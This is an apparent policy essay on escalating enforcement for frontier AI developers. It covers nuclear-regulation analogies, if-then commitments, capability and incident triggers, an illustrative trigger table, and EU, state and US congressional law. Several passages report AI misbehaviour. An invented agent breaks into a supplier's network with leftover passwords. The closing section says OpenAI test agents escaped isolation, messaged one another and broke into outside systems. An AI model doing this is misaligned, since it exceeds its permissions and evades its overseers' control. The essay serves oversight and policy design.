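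The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), an advocacy group, described how the matrix worked at a plant run by the Arizona Public Service Company. The owner first dismissed the plant's declining results as isolated occurrences and statistical anomalies. When the reactors moved into column 2, this triggered only extra inspections, but they were enough to test the owner's explanation, and they found several more "isolated occurrences". The plant fell further in the matrix, and the owner replaced its senior managers.

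The NRC can also depart from the matrix if its executive director approves and informs the commissioners. It did so 23 times between 2000 and early 2021, according to NRC's *ROP Action Matrix Deviations*. Seventeen departures added oversight and six reduced or postponed it. In 2006, for example, a red and a yellow indicator would have put the Waterford plant in column 4, but the NRC treated it as a column 1 plant because the actual risk was very low. At Indian Point, the NRC added oversight for years, partly because of contaminated groundwater. Staff review each departure to see whether the rules need to change.

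The rules became milder in 2026. Previously, three white results in one area of performance put a plant in column 3. NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) records that in January the commissioners agreed to stop adding white results together and to stop counting white findings that operators identify themselves. NRC staff had argued in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025) that operators would look harder for faults if they got credit for finding them. This reasoning is good and applies to AI developers too.

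The case for no longer adding up white results is weaker. Staff pointed out that no plant had reached column 3 that way since 2015. But the record would look the same if the rule had worked by making operators take care to avoid a third white result. A plant with four white results in one area now stays in the same column as a plant with one. In a published vote, one NRC commissioner wrote that the agency needed to understand the cumulative effects of its changes.

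Both systems spare officials from having to decide under pressure whether to act at all, and companies know in advance what will happen. They also commit the regulator to a measure that may miss the next danger or exaggerate a small one. The nuclear system handles varied problems better, but only because officials use much of their discretion when assigning a colour to a finding rather than when choosing the response, so an operator that cannot contest the inspection can still argue that the finding should be green.

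### If-then commitments

In AI, the idea of fixed triggers spread through if-then commitments. In such a commitment, a developer or regulator states that if a model gains a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and that the developer will delay the model if the safeguards are not ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop these commitments in 2023, explained them in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment.

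Karnofsky's main example is a model that could advise someone on making a chemical or biological weapon. The person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The commitment takes effect if the model would give this person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent. The developer may then release the model only if determined users would reliably fail to get such advice from it. The developer must also store the model so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

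Nobody can directly test whether a model enables people to build weapons, because the test would require them to build weapons, and most of the available tests are easier than the real task. A model that fails these tests is probably well short of the threshold, but one that passes may or may not have reached it. Karnofsky therefore recommends leaving a buffer by making safeguards compulsory when tests suggest that the capability is near.

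People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can accept the same commitment, because it requires little more than testing until the capability appears and safeguards once it does. Karnofsky warned that companies may abandon voluntary commitments when large profits are at stake, and that some might include an escape clause that releases them if a less careful rival is about to overtake them. Karnofsky also noted that the approach suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. Karnofsky thought that regulators might be able to turn proven commitments into rules about two years later, which would be now.

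### Which measures make good thresholds

The California report addresses the related question of which companies a rule should cover. Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible thresholds into four kinds, based on the developer's size and the model's cost, abilities and effect on society. They recommend choosing the kind that matches the rule's purpose. Headcount, for example, is a poor guide to danger because a small company can build a very capable model.

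Bommasani and colleagues also ask when the regulator can know the figure, how easily anyone can measure it and whether outsiders can check it. These questions also apply to triggers. A developer can estimate computing power before training starts, but cannot count a model's users until after release. Outsiders can repeat a capability test if they have access to the model, but may never see the training data. Bommasani and colleagues mention a New York law that let companies decide whether it covered them, and few complied.

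They conclude that computing power works best as an easy first filter for picking out models that need a closer look. It is a poor guide to how many people will use a model, and better methods keep reducing the amount needed for a given ability. They also want lawmakers to be able to replace a measure as well as update its value. The EU's AI Act has a safeguard of this kind in its scientific panel, which can alert the AI Office to a risky model that falls below the numerical thresholds.

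### Mehta's buffers

Mehta combines slow and fast measures in a scheme modelled on bank capital rules. The scheme covers models that developers use inside their own companies, often before anyone outside has seen them. Measures averaged over weeks or months set a basic level of safeguards, which Mehta calls a buffer. If a model crosses a danger threshold in a test, the controls tighten at once. Averages are harder to manipulate than a single result, and the immediate trigger responds to sudden jumps in ability.

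One measure estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

*ECAR* = *C* × *A* × *R*.

*ECAR* stands for effective compute-at-risk. *C* is the computing power used to train the model. *A* is the model's autonomy and *R* is its reach into other systems, each on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the industry.

In Mehta's example, a company uses a research agent with a *C* of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, an *A* of about 0.70 and an *R* of about 0.15. Their product is 3.15 × 10<sup>25</sup>, below the illustrative threshold of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> for the strictest tier. But the company has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so *A* could be as high as 0.85 and *R* as high as 0.25. Mehta uses these upper values, which give 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> and put the agent in the strictest tier. Withholding information can therefore lead to tighter controls. The agent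 also falls short on testing and on a score for consistent behaviour. It loses its ability to change code that feeds into the company's products until an independent audit is complete.

Companies have a reason to argue for low values of *A* and *R* in the formula, much as banks chose favourable assumptions for their risk calculations. To counter this, Mehta proposes audits and standard tables for assigning the values. The scheme also sets a minimum for *R*, because otherwise a model in complete isolation would score zero however capable it was.

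The relative scales also let an agent's score fall without the agent becoming any safer. If a rival builds an agent twice as autonomous as any before it, the original agent's *A* falls from 0.70 to 0.35 and its score halves. Mehta considers it an advantage that the scale moves with the industry, but a regulator would also need a fixed scale to notice that the whole industry had become riskier. Mehta accepts that the scheme could give false assurance, because it builds estimates on other estimates and there are no accounting records to audit them against.

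### Capabilities

A capability trigger might start enforcement when a model breaks into four out of ten simulated company networks without human help. This class of signal can give the earliest warning of the five, because a model can cross the threshold before anyone misuses it. The warning may still be delayed by weeks, because full testing starts only after training.

False alarms can come from a model that has memorised similar tasks, or from an ability that works only in the laboratory. A developer can also lower its model's score on purpose by giving it poor instructions or too little time. The regulator can make this harder by keeping some tasks secret and running them itself. The signal mainly supports regime-level escalation, because other developers are likely to reach the same ability soon afterwards. It supports action against a single company only if the law already bases required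 safeguards on a model's capabilities.

### Incidents and near misses

A regulator can base enforcement on the number of confirmed events of a defined type, or on a single event above a set severity. Counts need to be adjusted for how much the AI systems are used. If reported intrusions by AI agents rise from 4 to 12 a quarter while the agents do five times as much work, reported intrusions per unit of work have fallen by 40 percent.

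Incident reports arrive later than capability results, sometimes months after the event, because someone has to notice the incident first. A rise in reports may be a false alarm if a new rule has made companies report more. Underreporting is also common. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that many people fail to report bad reactions to vaccines even where reporting is compulsory. They suggest starting with a narrow definition of an incident so that trivial reports do not hide the important ones.

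A company can most easily game this signal by not looking for near misses. A regulator can discourage that by treating near misses more leniently when the company found and reported them itself, as the NRC now does with white findings. An incident at one company supports action directed at that company, but if similar incidents occur at several companies, the cause may be a practice they share. Mehta's scheme, for instance, raises an alert when one type of jailbreak, a method of getting a model to ignore its restrictions, works on models from two or more developers within a reporting period.

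### Developers' conduct

Broken promises are easy to measure when they came with deadlines. A regulator can record how many days late a report was, how many promised tests a company skipped and how often it weakened its safety framework. A missed deadline is visible immediately, but a false statement may stay hidden until an employee or an outside evaluator exposes it.

Changes to a safety framework cause the most false alarms, because a company may only be dropping a test that no longer works. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its earlier commitments to pause and adopted roadmaps and risk reports instead, but this change alone did not show whether its models had become less safe. A regulator can ask how each change affects the safeguards on the next model.

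A company can game a signal based on broken promises by promising very little. Judging companies only by their own promises would also be hardest on those that promise the most, so the regulator needs a common minimum standard as well. Bad conduct supports escalating enforcement against a company if it has broken an existing law. Repeated breaches of a voluntary pledge are instead evidence for making the pledge a legal requirement.

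### Coverage

A pledge that covers every frontier developer stops doing so as soon as a company that has not signed releases an equally capable model. The regulator can check for this by giving the same tests to models from signatories and non-signatories. It may not learn of a non-signatory until that company releases its model, although cloud providers could notice a large training run earlier.

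A newcomer that hasn't signed the voluntary commitments is a false alarm if its model does well on popular tests but lacks the dangerous ability in question, or if the company already has equivalent safeguards. A company could avoid a threshold based on computing power by training its model on the output of a larger one. Gaps in coverage are almost exclusively a reason to make the rules binding for the whole industry, because a company that never signed has broken no commitment. But a national law helps only if it applies to the newcomer, for instance because the company sells its model in the country.

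### Loss of visibility

Sometimes a regulator can no longer check what developers tell it. A company may withdraw access or redact the evidence, or its models may become so capable that they pass every test, and the tests no longer measure the limits of what they can do. A regulator could track this loss by measuring the share of a company's main safety claims that outside evaluators can confirm. If nobody tracks it, the loss may go unnoticed for a long time, because it produces no event to report.

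A regulator that has lost its own experts will also confirm fewer claims, and should not blame the companies for that. Some secrecy is also legitimate. Companies can game the measure by padding their reports with claims that are easy to confirm, so the regulator should choose which claims count. If one company stops giving the regulator access, action against that company makes sense. If the tests have stopped working at every company, the regulator needs better tests and perhaps a new law on access.

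Of the five signals, hiding records should have the lowest threshold for enforcement, because most of the others depend on those records. A company that hides them will appear to have no incidents and to keep all its promises.

### A trigger table

Imagine a country with a Frontier AI Authority. Its law requires developers to file safety reports and give the Authority access to their evidence. The Authority can pause a release, restrict an agent and punish false reports, but most safeguards are still voluntary. It might adopt this table:

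| Signal | Threshold | Who confirms it | Response | Deadline | Condition for stepping back down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Model breaks into 4 of 10 secret test networks unaided | Authority's testers and an outside laboratory | Wider release waits for a test of the safeguards | Order in 3 days, test in 30 | Outside testers cannot get past the safeguards |
| Incident at one company | 1 intrusion into an outsider's system, or 3 near misses of one type in a quarter | Investigators, from the company's logs | Company confines the agents to isolated networks; inspection | 3 days; inspection in 14 | Inspectors accept the repair, and two full quarters pass without a repeat |
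| Incidents across companies | Same type of intrusion at 2 companies within 90 days | Independent panel | Government publishes a draft law requiring the missing safeguard | 60 days | Panel finds unrelated causes; any law expires after 3 years unless renewed |
| Conduct | Report 14 days late, or a false statement that matters to safety | Authority's lawyers, after hearing the company | Formal notice for lateness; penalty proceedings for a false statement | 10 days | Four accurate reports in a row, all on time |
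| Coverage | Company outside the pledge matches the weakest signatory on the secret tests | Authority's testers | Invitation to sign; if the company refuses, a draft law covering all such companies | Invitation in 30 days, draft in 90 | Company signs and files reports for a year |
| Visibility | Evaluators cannot confirm a third or more of the main safety claims | Evaluators and the Authority's chief scientist | Order to open the evidence; wider release waits | 5 days | Release resumes once the share is below a third; extra checks end after two such reports |

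The numbers are invented, and a real regulator would set them according to the costs of acting early and late.

Three general rules should apply to the whole table. A good result on one signal does not cancel a trigger set off by another, just as a bank has to pass every capital test. If whoever has to confirm a signal misses the deadline, the response starts provisionally, so that nobody can block it by delay. The head of the Authority can choose a stricter or more lenient response than the table specifies but has to publish the reasons.

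Four of the triggers apply to individual companies. If there are five companies, and each trigger has a 5 percent chance per year of firing needlessly at any one of them, the Authority should expect about one false alarm a year (4 × 5 × 0.05). Its first response should therefore be one it can quickly undo. Most of the company-level responses here are pauses or inspections, and companies face penalties only for false statements.

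### A clear case

On 3 March an agent belonging to Alder, an invented developer, enters a hospital supplier's network without permission. Alder reports the intrusion the next day. By 6 March investigators have confirmed it from the logs, and Alder has to confine agents of that type to isolated networks. Inspectors arrive on 16 March and find that Alder had left working passwords in files the agent could read. Alder removes them, and the inspectors accept the fix before the end of the month. The second and third quarters pass without a repeat, so the restrictions end on 1 October.

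The Authority imposed no penalty, because Alder reported promptly and truthfully. It did not have to determine why the agent used the passwords, or whether Alder's managers had the right attitude. If another company's agent had used leftover passwords in the same way by 1 June, the case would have gone to the independent panel. The government might then have had to publish a draft law on how developers store passwords.

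### When the signals conflict

Birch, another invented developer, wants to offer its new model to ten times as many users. The model broke into three of the ten test networks, one short of the threshold. Birch has also reported two near misses of the same type this quarter, one short of the threshold for that signal. It files its reports on time, but it has blacked out so much evidence that outside evaluators can confirm only seven of its twelve main safety claims.

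According to the table, the five unconfirmed claims are enough to stop the expansion, although an official who averaged these signals would probably let Birch go ahead. The reassuring results are also weaker than they look. The count of near misses comes from Birch's own records, and the Authority ran its network test on only ten networks. A model that breaks into 40 percent of such networks on average would still break into three or fewer out of ten about 38 percent of the time.

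Birch objects that the missing evidence contains trade secrets, so the evaluators read it at the company's offices and take no copies. They can now confirm eleven of the twelve claims, and they find no unreported near misses in the logs. Meanwhile, the Authority's testers try the model on 30 more networks. It breaks into eight, bringing the total to 11 out of 40, or about 28 percent. The expansion goes ahead after three weeks.

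Birch lost three weeks of sales during the pause, which uncovered no danger. The Authority should record it as a false alarm, because a series of such records would show whether the visibility threshold is too strict. If the logs had contained a third near miss, the incident trigger would have fired too, and Birch would have had to explain why it had left the event out of its report.

Birch was also one step short of two other thresholds. The table doesn't count these near misses, just as the NRC's matrix no longer counts accumulated white results. The NRC's older rule was better on this point. The Authority could add a line to the table requiring inspectors to visit any company that is one step short on two signals in the same quarter. A visit is far less of a burden than a pause, and this rule would have given the Authority a reason to examine Birch's logs even if the company hadn't blacked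 out anything.

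## Deciding which duties and powers to make binding first

The hypothetical Authority could hold back Birch's expansion and open its records only because the law already allowed both. Legislatures rarely grant every such power at once, so someone has to decide which should come first. That decision should depend on how well people must understand a danger before a measure helps, and on how hard the measure is to undo if it proves a mistake.

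### From disclosure to licensing

| Duty or power | What someone has to know first | How hard it is to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of safety frameworks and test results | Which subjects companies should cover | Easy |
| Incident reports and whistleblower protection | Which events count as incidents | Easy |
| Access for outside evaluators | Who is competent and can keep secrets | Fairly easy |
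| Audits | What the auditor should compare the company with | Moderate, since auditors build businesses on the rule |
| Required safeguards | That the safeguard works | Hard, since companies design their systems around it |
| Power to block or withdraw a model | What evidence justifies an order against this model | An order is easy to lift, but lost customers may not return |
| Licensing | What makes any model safe enough to release | Hardest |

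Whistleblower protection requires the least understanding of AI's dangers. A law that forbids companies to sack an engineer for reporting a danger works even when no legislator has imagined that danger, because the engineer decides what to report.

Incident reporting rules must define an incident, and a poor definition leaves out important events. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the laws in California and New York generally require actual harm, such as a death or an injury, before an event counts as a safety incident. If someone stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report it under California's definition until someone got hurt. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts the theft itself as an incident.

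A compliance audit checks whether a company does what its own safety framework promises, which a competent outsider can do from records. An adequacy assessment judges whether the framework would keep the danger acceptably low, which requires reliable tests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law, points out that the blueprint's duties form a sequence and that its evaluations and audits rely on methods that do not yet exist. Compliance audits can therefore start years before adequacy assessments mean much, although a company with a careless framework can pass a compliance audit.

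Officials need strong evidence to block a model, but a legislature can give them the power to do so without it. Its first law can therefore include a blocking power reserved for emergencies and limit when officials may use it. Licensing stops every model until an official approves it, so officials must also assess the models that are safe.

### Whether evidence should come first

The usual argument for making disclosure, reporting and access duties binding first is that they are useful whether the danger turns out to be large or small. The American pipeline and road safety agencies offer some support, since they kept their reporting rules while other rules failed. But the evidence these duties produce helps a government decide only if it might change the decision.

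In the earlier ten-year calculation, binding a duty at once with no possibility of repeal gained $2.5 billion on average, while studying it for two years and then binding it only if it worked well gained $3 billion. The $3 billion depends on the legislature acting on good evidence. If there is only an even chance that it will, the gain falls to $1.5 billion, which is less than the gain from binding the duty at once. Studying the duty first is better only if the chance that the legislature will act is above five in six.

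Few officials could honestly put the chance that high. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies disclosed that month that their agents had broken into outside systems during tests, and that Republican senators still blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. A legislature can improve the odds by writing the next step into the same law, for example by letting a regulator require a safeguard once an independent panel finds that it works.

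Evidence duties also can't stop a harm that occurs before anyone has read the reports, which is a reason to pair them with an emergency power from the start.

### When disclosure stands in for action

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, combined disclosure, outside audits and whistleblower protection (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). *The best AI bill Congress hasn’t introduced yet*, a broadly friendly commentary, said the bill would give the government visibility but not control. If an audit went badly, the company would have to disclose the result and might pay a penalty, but "the release ships anyway". The commentary still considered the bill a clear improvement, because the government could see almost nothing without it.

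Disclosure sometimes works without further powers, because customers, insurers and journalists can react to it. The fall in American chemical plants' toxic emissions may be an example, although King and Lenox did not test whether compulsory reporting caused it. Readers can use emissions data to compare factories, but few customers could tell from a safety framework whether a model is likely to deceive its developer.

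A disclosure law does the most damage when it replaces stronger powers. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026, which grew out of the discussion draft, would have immediately overridden state laws on catastrophic AI risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the private auditors meant to replace state oversight would take years to establish, and that the override had no end date. Until those auditors were in place, neither the states nor the federal government would have had much to enforce.

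Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, made a similar criticism of a draft Anthropic circulated to lawmakers. Hashim considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. An official who receives such a proposal should list the powers it would abolish next to the information it would produce.

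### The European Union's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had every power in the table except licensing. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that these powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. The AI Act arranges them roughly in the order an investigation would need them.

The Commission can first demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, it can evaluate the model. It may appoint independent experts to do this and require access to the model through its ordinary interface or source code. It can then require the provider to comply with the Act, to reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

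Before it requires any of these measures, the AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter. This is a mild form of firm-level escalation, because the company chooses the remedy but can no longer abandon it.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grounds for a fine include breaking the Act's substantive rules, refusing to provide information, giving misleading answers, denying access to a model and ignoring a required measure. Concealing evidence therefore carries the same maximum penalty as the violation that the evidence might reveal. The provider can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, lower or raise the fine.

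The Act places broad duties on providers of the most advanced models, which it presumes to be those trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Providers must test these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Code of Practice turns these duties into steps an inspector can check. For example, the Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", while the Code allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

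A signatory can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until official European standards replace it, and the Commission takes Code commitments into account when it sets a fine. According to the Commission's guidelines, a provider that has not signed may receive more requests for information. The Commission must show a breach of the Act to fine a provider, and a departure from the Code is not enough by itself. A signatory that ignored its commitments would still have difficulty explaining how else it had complied.

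A code let the EU make broad duties binding before it knew which detailed measures worked, and the EU can revise those details without a new statute. The postponed rules for high-risk systems had no similar interim guide as their deadline approached.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model. It must also tell the office about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects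 employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report a danger.

Under California's SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. The law does not let the state test a model or stop its release.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, reviewed California's SB 53 a year after it passed. During that year, hypothetical dangers became documented ones, as models exploited unknown software flaws and gained access to outside databases. The report supports SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy but finds that much remains undecided, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks must be, and how officials should sort incident information. It concludes that California needs more people able to evaluate models, fuller reporting of serious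 incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

These lessons concern how to run a disclosure law and do not show that the law made developers safer. The report's lead writer also helped write the earlier study that proposed the approach, so the report's support for the general idea is weaker evidence than its list of shortcomings. That list suggests that other governments should decide who will read the disclosures, and what they will do with them, before the first one arrives.

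New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, will take effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law dropped that prohibition. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as all concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

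The deleted prohibition would have been hard to enforce because nobody had defined "unreasonable risk" in terms a tester could measure. Without it, however, New York, like California, can punish a company for hiding a danger but has no power under the Act to stop the company from releasing a dangerous model it has described honestly.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three substantial frontier AI bills. Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November and then a discussion draft. The comparison below follows *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), except that the start date for FRONTIER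 comes from the bill's July text.

| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who can block a model | Commerce Department | Commerce Department, by withholding approval | Commerce Secretary |
| Do safety standards bind? | No federal safety standards | Every release needs approval | Yes, the government sets them |
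| Timing | Frameworks and audits one year after enactment | Approval before release | Emergency orders almost at once; most duties after 18 months |
| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |

FRONTIER is closest to the evidence-first approach. Under the bill's July text, developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years and have revenue above $50 million would have to publish a framework and pay for a yearly compliance audit. Those that have spent at least $10 billion and have revenue above $5 billion would also face an adequacy assessment by a licensed private organisation. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, says developers would have 72 hours to report an incident.

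Under the July text, assessors judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. The text sets no limit on the risk. An assessor who expects a model to speed up the search for new medicines could therefore approve a level of danger that another would reject, and neither could show that the other had misapplied the law. A fixed limit for one well-understood hazard would be easier to enforce.

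MONITOR would require a licence for advanced models, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If developers already wait for informal clearance, a statute would slow them less than it might seem, and could give them written criteria. Officials would still have to decide whether each new model is safe enough, using tests that may miss dangers.

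SAFE goes furthest, since it would let CAISI require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them, and to keep people overseeing the work. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Nobody yet knows what rate of growth would be safe, so such a limit should be temporary and adjustable. The sponsors say the law would adapt as the technology changes and leave states free to adopt stronger rules (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

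Hashim and colleagues think SAFE's biggest problem is the 18-month wait before most of its duties take effect. The government may well need that long to write safety standards, but it doesn't need it for incident reports, which the largest developers already file in California. Separate start dates would let reporting begin within months without rushing the standards. The emergency power is available early, as it should be.

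None of the three bills is likely to pass soon in its present form. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that it has not passed by then.

### Eleven days of revenue

For a frontier developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion, the largest fine the EU allows is 3 percent of turnover, or $1.5 billion. That equals about 11 days of revenue, as it would for any company that pays the full 3 percent. The alternative maximum of €15 million matters only for a provider with a turnover below €500 million.

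The American penalties are much smaller than the EU's. California's maximum of $1 million is about ten and a half minutes of this company's revenue, and New York's $3 million is about half an hour. The July version of FRONTIER allowed up to $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). At that rate, a single violation would have to continue for about four years to cost as much as the EU's maximum fine.

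A fine of $1.5 billion may still be too small to deter a company once it allows for the chance that nobody detects the breach. The cost of a stop order, by contrast, rises with the value of the model. If a new model earns $40 million a day in profit, a 60-day stop costs the company $2.4 billion, and its losses pass the maximum fine on the 38th day. A developer racing its competitors may also care more about losing two months than about losing the money.

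But a company will discount an order that it thinks the regulator would never dare to issue. Suppose the regulator would impose the maximum fine in 80 percent of cases where it finds a serious breach, making the expected cost of the fine $1.2 billion. The regulator would have to order the 60-day stop in at least half of those cases for its expected cost to match the fine's. If hospitals and banks rely on the model, the regulator might order the stop in only 5 percent of cases, and its expected cost would fall to $120 million.

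For that reason, a narrower order can deter more than a complete shutdown. Suppose the regulator would forbid the company to accept new customers for the model in 90 percent of cases, and the ban would cost the company $10 million a day. Over 60 days the expected cost is $540 million, more than four times that of the shutdown. The regulator can also impose a fine.

Stop orders are most useful before a release or soon after it, while few people depend on the model and most of the harm can still be avoided. They do little about a model whose weights anyone can download, or about a false report a company filed last year, for which a fine is the better penalty. Losing its permits cost Cruise far more than its fines did, which fits this reasoning, though it is only one case.

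A bipartisan U.S. bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that Florida has gone to court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

FRONTIER's July text would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. That means a present or impending danger that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. By comparison, a British factory inspector can stop a machine that might seriously injure one person. An agent that had broken into ten companies' networks, at a cost of $20 million each, would not meet the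 bill's test unless a much worse incident was imminent. The bill would work better if it also allowed a milder order for dangers of that size, such as confining the agent to isolated networks.

### Staff, access and secrecy

Companies have little reason to fear a power that no one can use. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the tasks that the July bill expected of one new office in the Commerce Department, including licensing and supervising the private assessors, deciding which changes to a model or framework count as substantial, reviewing the coverage thresholds, reading every incident report, collecting fees, and advising on emergency orders. Several of the rules were due within 180 days.

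The funding under discussion is modest. The Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. A single maximum fine in the example above would cover 15 years of that funding. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a separate bill to establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress has to vote separately to provide any funding it authorises.

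Officials can estimate how many staff a power requires before asking for that power. Suppose five developers each release six models a year, and testing each model takes four people three weeks. That is 360 person-weeks a year, or about eight full-time testers. An emergency power also needs someone on duty around the clock, which takes about five people per post. These numbers are small for a government, but recruiting is harder because the developers want to hire the same people. A sensible law would let the office pay above normal government rates. It would also delay a testing duty, but not a reporting duty, if the testers have not yet been hired.

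The staff also need a legal right of access, which METR lacks. SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could test models before internal use and before release. To guard against capture, the agency should rotate these evaluators and have a second team repeat some of their tests.

FRONTIER relies instead on private organisations, which need protection from pressure by their clients. The July text prohibits financial interests between a company and its compliance auditor, but the company may pay for the work and can presumably hire a more agreeable auditor the next year. A regulator could remove this pressure by assigning auditors and collecting their fees from the developers. For the separate adequacy assessments, the bill requires the government to check each organisation's independence from the AI industry, and the Government Accountability Office to report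 on it yearly.

It also threatens an assessor with losing its licence if models it verified prove inadequately protected, unless the assessor had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate repair that the company failed to make. This discourages lenient reports, but it may encourage an assessor to list every weakness it can imagine, with the same risk of hiding the serious ones as at Silicon Valley Bank. Assessors should have to say which few faults they would repair first.

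A regulator that collects test results, incident reports and descriptions of unrepaired flaws becomes an attractive target for spies and criminals. It can reduce the danger by examining model weights on the developer's own machines and keeping no copy. It should have secure systems for the documents it does need before companies have to send them. The July text of FRONTIER calls for a secure way to submit reports, but a rule issued in 180 days is of little use if the secure systems take two years to build.

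### Review dates and ways back down

Laws on fast-moving technology need regular revision, and their review clauses should let regulators both raise and lower thresholds. The July text of FRONTIER requires the Commerce Department to review its rules for safety frameworks every year and its coverage thresholds every two years, but the department may only raise the thresholds. If better methods let a developer build a dangerous model with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the department could not lower the threshold to cover it without another act of Congress. The European Commission, by contrast, can adjust its threshold as methods and hardware improve.

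The bill handles outdated tests better because it requires the department to revoke an assessor's licence if new technology makes the assessor's methods obsolete. Companies therefore can't rely on an outdated test indefinitely.

A legislature can also make a duty expire unless it votes to renew it. Suppose there is a three in four chance that a duty proves worthwhile, and a 40 percent chance that the legislature is deadlocked on the renewal date. With automatic expiry, deadlock ends a good duty in 30 cases out of 100. If the duty continues until repealed, deadlock preserves a bad one in 10 cases out of 100. Expiry makes sense for duties that are more likely to fail, or that do great damage when they fail, such as detailed technical requirements. Reporting duties and whistleblower protections should continue until repealed, subject to review, because without them nobody could tell whether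 the other duties had worked.

An invented schedule for a new law could combine these points:

| Time after enactment | What takes effect | How it can end or change |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Whistleblower protection; emergency orders | Each order lapses after 30 days unless the regulator publishes reasons for renewing it |
| 3 months | Incident reports, including thefts of model weights and near misses | The regulator can drop kinds of report that prove useless |
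| 6 months | Published safety frameworks; access for government evaluators | Yearly review, with power to raise or lower the thresholds |
| 12 months | Yearly compliance audits | Two clean audits earn a company a shorter one |
| 24 months | Safeguards that an independent panel has found to work | Each expires after three years unless renewed; companies may use an equivalent |

To use an emergency order on the first day, the regulator would need its first staff in place before the law passed, or at least on loan from another agency. If the panel found no safeguard that worked, nothing new would become binding at 24 months, but the panel would have to publish which safeguards it had tested and why they had failed.

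This schedule sets no date for licensing. By the second year the legislature would have incident reports, audits and the evaluators' own tests, and could check what the models that officials would have refused went on to do. If the officials had usually been right, the case for requiring their approval in advance would be much stronger.

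## The 2026 record tested against the signals

The trigger table for the Frontier AI Authority used invented numbers and companies. In July 2026, real AI agents being tested broke into the systems of a company that had no part in the test, and officials in Washington and Brussels had to respond with their existing powers.

### Nine weeks at OpenAI

In May and June 2026 OpenAI tested several research models, which were still in training, on their ability to exploit security flaws. Many of the agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. They got around both restrictions, left messages for one another, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and later into Hugging Face. No person directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief published on 21 September by the Independent International Scientific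 Panel on AI, a UN body of 40 experts.

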